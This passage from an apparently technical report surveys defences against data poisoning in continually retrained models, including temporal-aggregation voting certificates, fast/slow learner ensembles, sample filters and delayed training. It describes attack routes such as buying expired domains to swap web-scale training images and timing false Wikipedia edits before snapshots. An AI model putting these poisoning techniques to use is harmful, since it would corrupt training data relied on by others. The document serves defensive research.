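A guarantee based on duration is harder to obtain, because the attack could have happened at any time. Suppose 15 models vote for Politics and nine, the three newest and the six oldest, vote for World News. An attack begun in the last five months could change at most two Politics votes, because the three newest models already vote for World News, so the prediction is safe. But an attack on three of the middle months could change three Politics votes and produce a tie, so the guarantee covers only durations of up to two months (own arithmetic).

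Training each model on more than one month of data weakens the guarantee further. With n = 3, the models completed in March, April and May all train on samples from March. An attack in March and April therefore reaches the four models completed from March to June. In general, an attack of duration τ can reach τ + n − 1 models. The table shows the effect for k = 24 when ties go to the rival (calculated for this report).

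| Months of data per model, n | Models reached by a 1-month attack | Models reached by a 3-month attack | Longest attack that a unanimous vote withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 months |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 months |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 months |
| 9 | 9 | 11 | 3 months |
| 12 | 12 | 14 | None |

The guarantee based on earliness doesn't have this problem. If the attack falls within the last τ months, the later models that would also have been trained on the poisoned data don't exist yet.

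Wang and Feizi tested 20 combinations of n and k on their news headlines. With n = 1 and k = 24, they certified a sizable share of the predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They counted only correct predictions, and the best single model was right about 54% of the time, so nearly half of the headlines could not count under any setting. Raising k greatly improved both guarantees and lowered accuracy only mildly. Raising n made the duration guarantee much weaker, as the formula predicts.

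An operator can also use the certificates to assess possible past attacks, because the theorems hold whether or not the current data are clean. If the 24 monthly models vote 20 to 4 for a label, an attack could have changed the result only if it lasted at least eight months (own arithmetic).

### Slow adaptation and false dates

Voting resists drift in the same way as it resists an attack. If the news site renamed a category, a model trained on the newest month would learn the new name after one month, but with 24 monthly models the new name would take 12 or 13 months to win the vote (own arithmetic). The overall loss of accuracy was small, probably because the right category for most headlines stayed the same over the two years. The average could still hide large losses in a few categories, possibly including World News, where longer windows had sharply lowered a single model's accuracy.

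The extra computation is modest. The operator trains one model per period, as with ordinary periodic retraining, and reuses the older ones. All 24 models process each new input, but they can share the step that converts the headline into numbers.

Temporal aggregation suits a sliding window measured in whole periods. It can also work with a learner that takes one gradient step per sample, provided the operator starts a fresh learner each period and freezes it when the period ends. The guarantee would fail if a learner continued from the previous period's parameters, because old poisoned data would then affect every later voter. It would also fail if an earlier model chose or labelled the training data for later ones, as in the gradual attacks on network detectors (own inference).

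An attack that lasts longer than the certified duration can defeat the vote, and so can false dates. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied image collections that consist of lists of web addresses. When a domain on such a list expires, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For many of the collections, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images for no more than $60. If the operator assigns images to periods by the dates on the list, such an attacker could place poison in all 24 periods at once (own inference).

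The operator can prevent this by using the date the system first stored the content. The operator can also check each download against a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues found that strict checking would discard a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack, so most of the changes were probably harmless, such as resizing.

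### A guarantee for updates on single samples

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to temporal aggregation and applies directly to most-recent-sample updates. Its learner computes new parameters θ' from the current parameters θ and one new sample. Each sample is poisoned with a fixed probability. The attacker sees everything the learner has done so far and picks each poisoned sample from a permitted set, such as all points within a certain distance of the honest mean.

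Their certificate is an upper limit on the attacker's average success over a long stream. It uses an arbitrary function λ of the parameters. Once the learner has settled into a steady pattern, λ rises as much as it falls, so its average change per update is zero. Adding that change to the attacker's gain leaves the average gain as it was. The average therefore can't exceed the maximum of

expected λ(θ') − λ(θ) + gain(θ)

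over all parameters and all permitted poisoned samples. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, and a good choice gives a tight one.

For the running average, λ can be a multiple of the squared error. Suppose the detector tracks one number with α = 0.02, honest readings have a standard deviation of 0.25, and 5% of readings come from an attacker who must stay within 1 of the honest mean. The best certificate of this form guarantees a mean squared error of at most 0.0044. An attacker who always sends readings 1 above the honest mean causes an error of 0.0036, so the true worst case lies between the two values. Without an attack, the error is 0.0006 (own arithmetic).

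Bose and colleagues also computed certificates for linear classifiers of images, with 1% to 5% of samples poisoned. None of the three attacks they tried exceeded the certified limit. They chose the step size and the parameter penalty by computing certificates on related tasks, such as telling fours from nines, and then used those settings on the real task. Poor settings made the learner much more vulnerable.

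For the mean, they propose adding random noise to each update and report much lower errors under attack. This result is hard to explain because, in their own formula, the certificate only gets worse as the noise grows, and the noise would not weaken an attack that always sends the same distant point (own derivation).

Bose and colleagues call temporal aggregation the closest earlier work but object that its attacker poisons a fixed dataset all at once. The objection seems too strong, because the voting guarantee holds for any content in the poisoned periods, including content the attacker chose in response to the model (own inference). The bigger difference is that temporal aggregation limits how long the attacker can poison the data but not how many samples, while Bose and colleagues' certificate limits the share of poisoned samples but not the duration. The certificate also assumes that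 honest data never drift, and it limits only an average, so it can't rule out a brief error just large enough for one intrusion.

### Combining a fast and a slow learner

Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, run two classifiers on the same stream. One uses a large step size and follows drift quickly, while the other uses a small step size and hardly reacts to a burst of poisoned data. The system outputs a weighted average of the two and adjusts the weights according to how well each classifier does on separate validation data.

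For example, suppose a system combines two running averages with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, and 20 poisoned samples arrive in a row, each 10 away from where both averages start. The fast average moves by 8.8 and the slow one by 0.02. The combination moves by 8.1 if the fast average has 92% of the weight, but by only 0.7 if it has 8% (own arithmetic). The protection therefore depends on how soon the system shifts weight to the slow average.

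Collinge and colleagues tested this with the same two step sizes on images of handwritten digits, using classifiers that learned in batches of 32. During the attack, about 17% of the samples were poisoned. The fast classifier's weight fell from the permitted maximum of 0.92 to the minimum of 0.08, which substantially reduced the damage. Once the fast classifier had recovered, its weight rose again.

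The adjustment relied on 200 clean validation samples that the attacker couldn't alter. The method therefore needs the same trusted information that would separate drift from an attack. If the trusted samples are old, real drift makes the fast classifier look inaccurate, and the system switches to the slow one when it should adapt. Collinge and colleagues suggest using recent training samples instead, but an attacker can poison those too, to make the captured classifier look accurate (own inference).

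An operator could combine a short and a long sliding window in the same way. Either version fails if an attack lasts long enough to move the slow learner. At a step size of 0.0001, a running average moves halfway to a new centre in about 6,900 samples (own arithmetic).

### Rejecting suspicious samples

Collinge and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects a sample before training if the current classifier gives the sample's label a probability below a threshold β.

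In their test, the attacker supplied about 10% of the samples and tried to make the classifier confuse sixes with nines. Without a defence, the error between these digits rose from 12% to 25%. With β = 0.1, the attack had no effect, and the filter did no harm when there was no attack. However, the attacker had not designed the samples to pass the filter. An attacker who knows β could get past it with a gradual attack like those on network detectors.

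The digits didn't drift either. If a kind of request that used to be harmless becomes a sign of attack, a confident classifier gives the new label a low probability. It then rejects the samples that would correct it, and nothing in the rule stops this from continuing (own inference). A lower β reduces this risk but lets in more poisoned samples.

#### Filters based on position

Other filters check a sample's position instead of the classifier's opinion of it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied three such filters for a linear classifier that takes one gradient step per sample:

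- The norm filter rejects samples too far from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero.
- The centroid filter rejects samples too far from the centre of their labelled class.
- The slab filter also measures the distance from the class centre, but only along the line that joins the two class centres.

The norm filter is always a weak defence. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples an attacker needs to get within a distance ε of the target classifier grows only as log(1/ε), because each sample reduces the remaining distance by at least a fixed fraction. A stricter norm limit slows the attack roughly in proportion, but it also removes clean data.

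The other two filters can stop some attacks completely if their thresholds are strict enough. The centroid filter becomes weak when its threshold exceeds the distance from the origin to either class centre. The region it accepts then includes the origin, so the attacker can send samples near the origin that push the classifier in any direction. The slab filter becomes weak in a similar way, but in the experiments it still blocked the attacks with a threshold loose enough to keep 70% to 80% of the clean samples.

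Those attacks added 80 to 200 samples at the end of the stream and targeted the final model. A second set of experiments placed poisoned samples at random positions, as 10% of each stream, and counted errors throughout the stream. The slab filter again did best on all four datasets and the norm filter did worst, although the centroid filter was no better than the norm filter on film reviews. The lowest error rates mostly came from thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the samples.

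Results also depended on how hard the task was. On a medical dataset with nine inputs, clean samples quickly repaired the damage. On the film reviews, with 100 inputs, a weak filter allowed more errors than there were poisoned samples. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with an extreme case of 10,000 inputs in which each clean sample carries information about only one input. An attacker who adds one sample for every ten clean ones can then cause errors on at least half of the first million clean samples. About 1,000 poisoned samples arrive between two clean ones that carry information about the same input (own arithmetic), and each poisoned sample can affect every input a little.

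These filters work with either update policy, because they check each sample before it enters the window or changes the parameters. However, they can severely limit adaptation to drift. Wang and colleagues compute the class centres from clean data collected before the stream starts and assume that the attacker can't change them. If a filter keeps 90% of normally distributed readings and honest traffic then shifts by three standard deviations, only about 9% of the new readings pass (own arithmetic). Recomputing the centres from the stream would solve this problem but let the attacker move the filter. The slab filter is also vulnerable to backdoors, because it doesn't restrict changes at right angles to the line between the classes (own inference).

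### Holding new data back

The simplest defence based on age is to wait before training on new data. If the operator holds back the last h periods of data, no attack with an earliness of h or less can affect any prediction (own inference). Temporal aggregation can certify only some predictions, but it also covers attacks that began long ago and have ended, which waiting does not.

The newest data deserve particular caution. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compares attacks at different stages of federated training, in which many devices contribute to one model. False labels had little effect on most models when they came in the middle of training, but did more damage when they came at the end or throughout. Outlier detection helped less against direct changes to the model's parameters when these came at the end. Online learners don't have a last stage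 of training, but every prediction comes just after the latest update, so the newest data may carry a similar risk.

Waiting is most valuable if someone checks the data in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues show this with Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots that many language models train on. An attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when an article will be copied into the snapshot. A false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the article minutes later. The researchers estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles this way if nothing else stopped the attack.

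They propose holding each snapshot and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many would remain in the snapshot. These figures count only edits that somebody eventually reversed, so they leave out false edits that nobody noticed (own inference). Less active articles would need a longer wait.

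Most data streams have no volunteer editors, so the operator of the traffic detector has to use the waiting time to run their own test, such as the check on false alarms.

The drawback is added lag, similar to the late labels that *DT-GOL* (2026) studies for learners that update on one sample at a time. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured the effect of late labels using CLOC, a stream of photographs whose locations the model predicts. Each step brought 128 new images, and the learner trained on labelled images from a large store that dropped the oldest first.

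| Delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| 10 steps | 15.8% |
| 50 steps | 12.8% |
| 100 steps | 11.7% |

About half of the loss came from the first ten steps. Under steady drift, the formula for the traffic detector's centre would predict the opposite, with short delays causing little loss and long ones a lot. One possible reason is that neighbouring photographs resemble each other, so even a short wait removes the most useful examples (own inference). An operator therefore has to measure the effect of a short wait on their own stream and can't assume it is small.

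More computation didn't make up for the delay, and neither did any of 12 existing methods that learn from the newest unlabelled images. Botos and colleagues had more success with a method that uses the newest images only to select similar labelled images from the store to train on. In some settings, it closed the gap completely.

This could suit a system that deliberately holds data back, because new samples would influence training before the operator trusts their labels. An attacker could still steer the choice of old samples but couldn't add a false label until the waiting period ended (own inference). Neither version stops a patient attacker whose samples pass the check, because he only has to send them earlier by the length of the wait.
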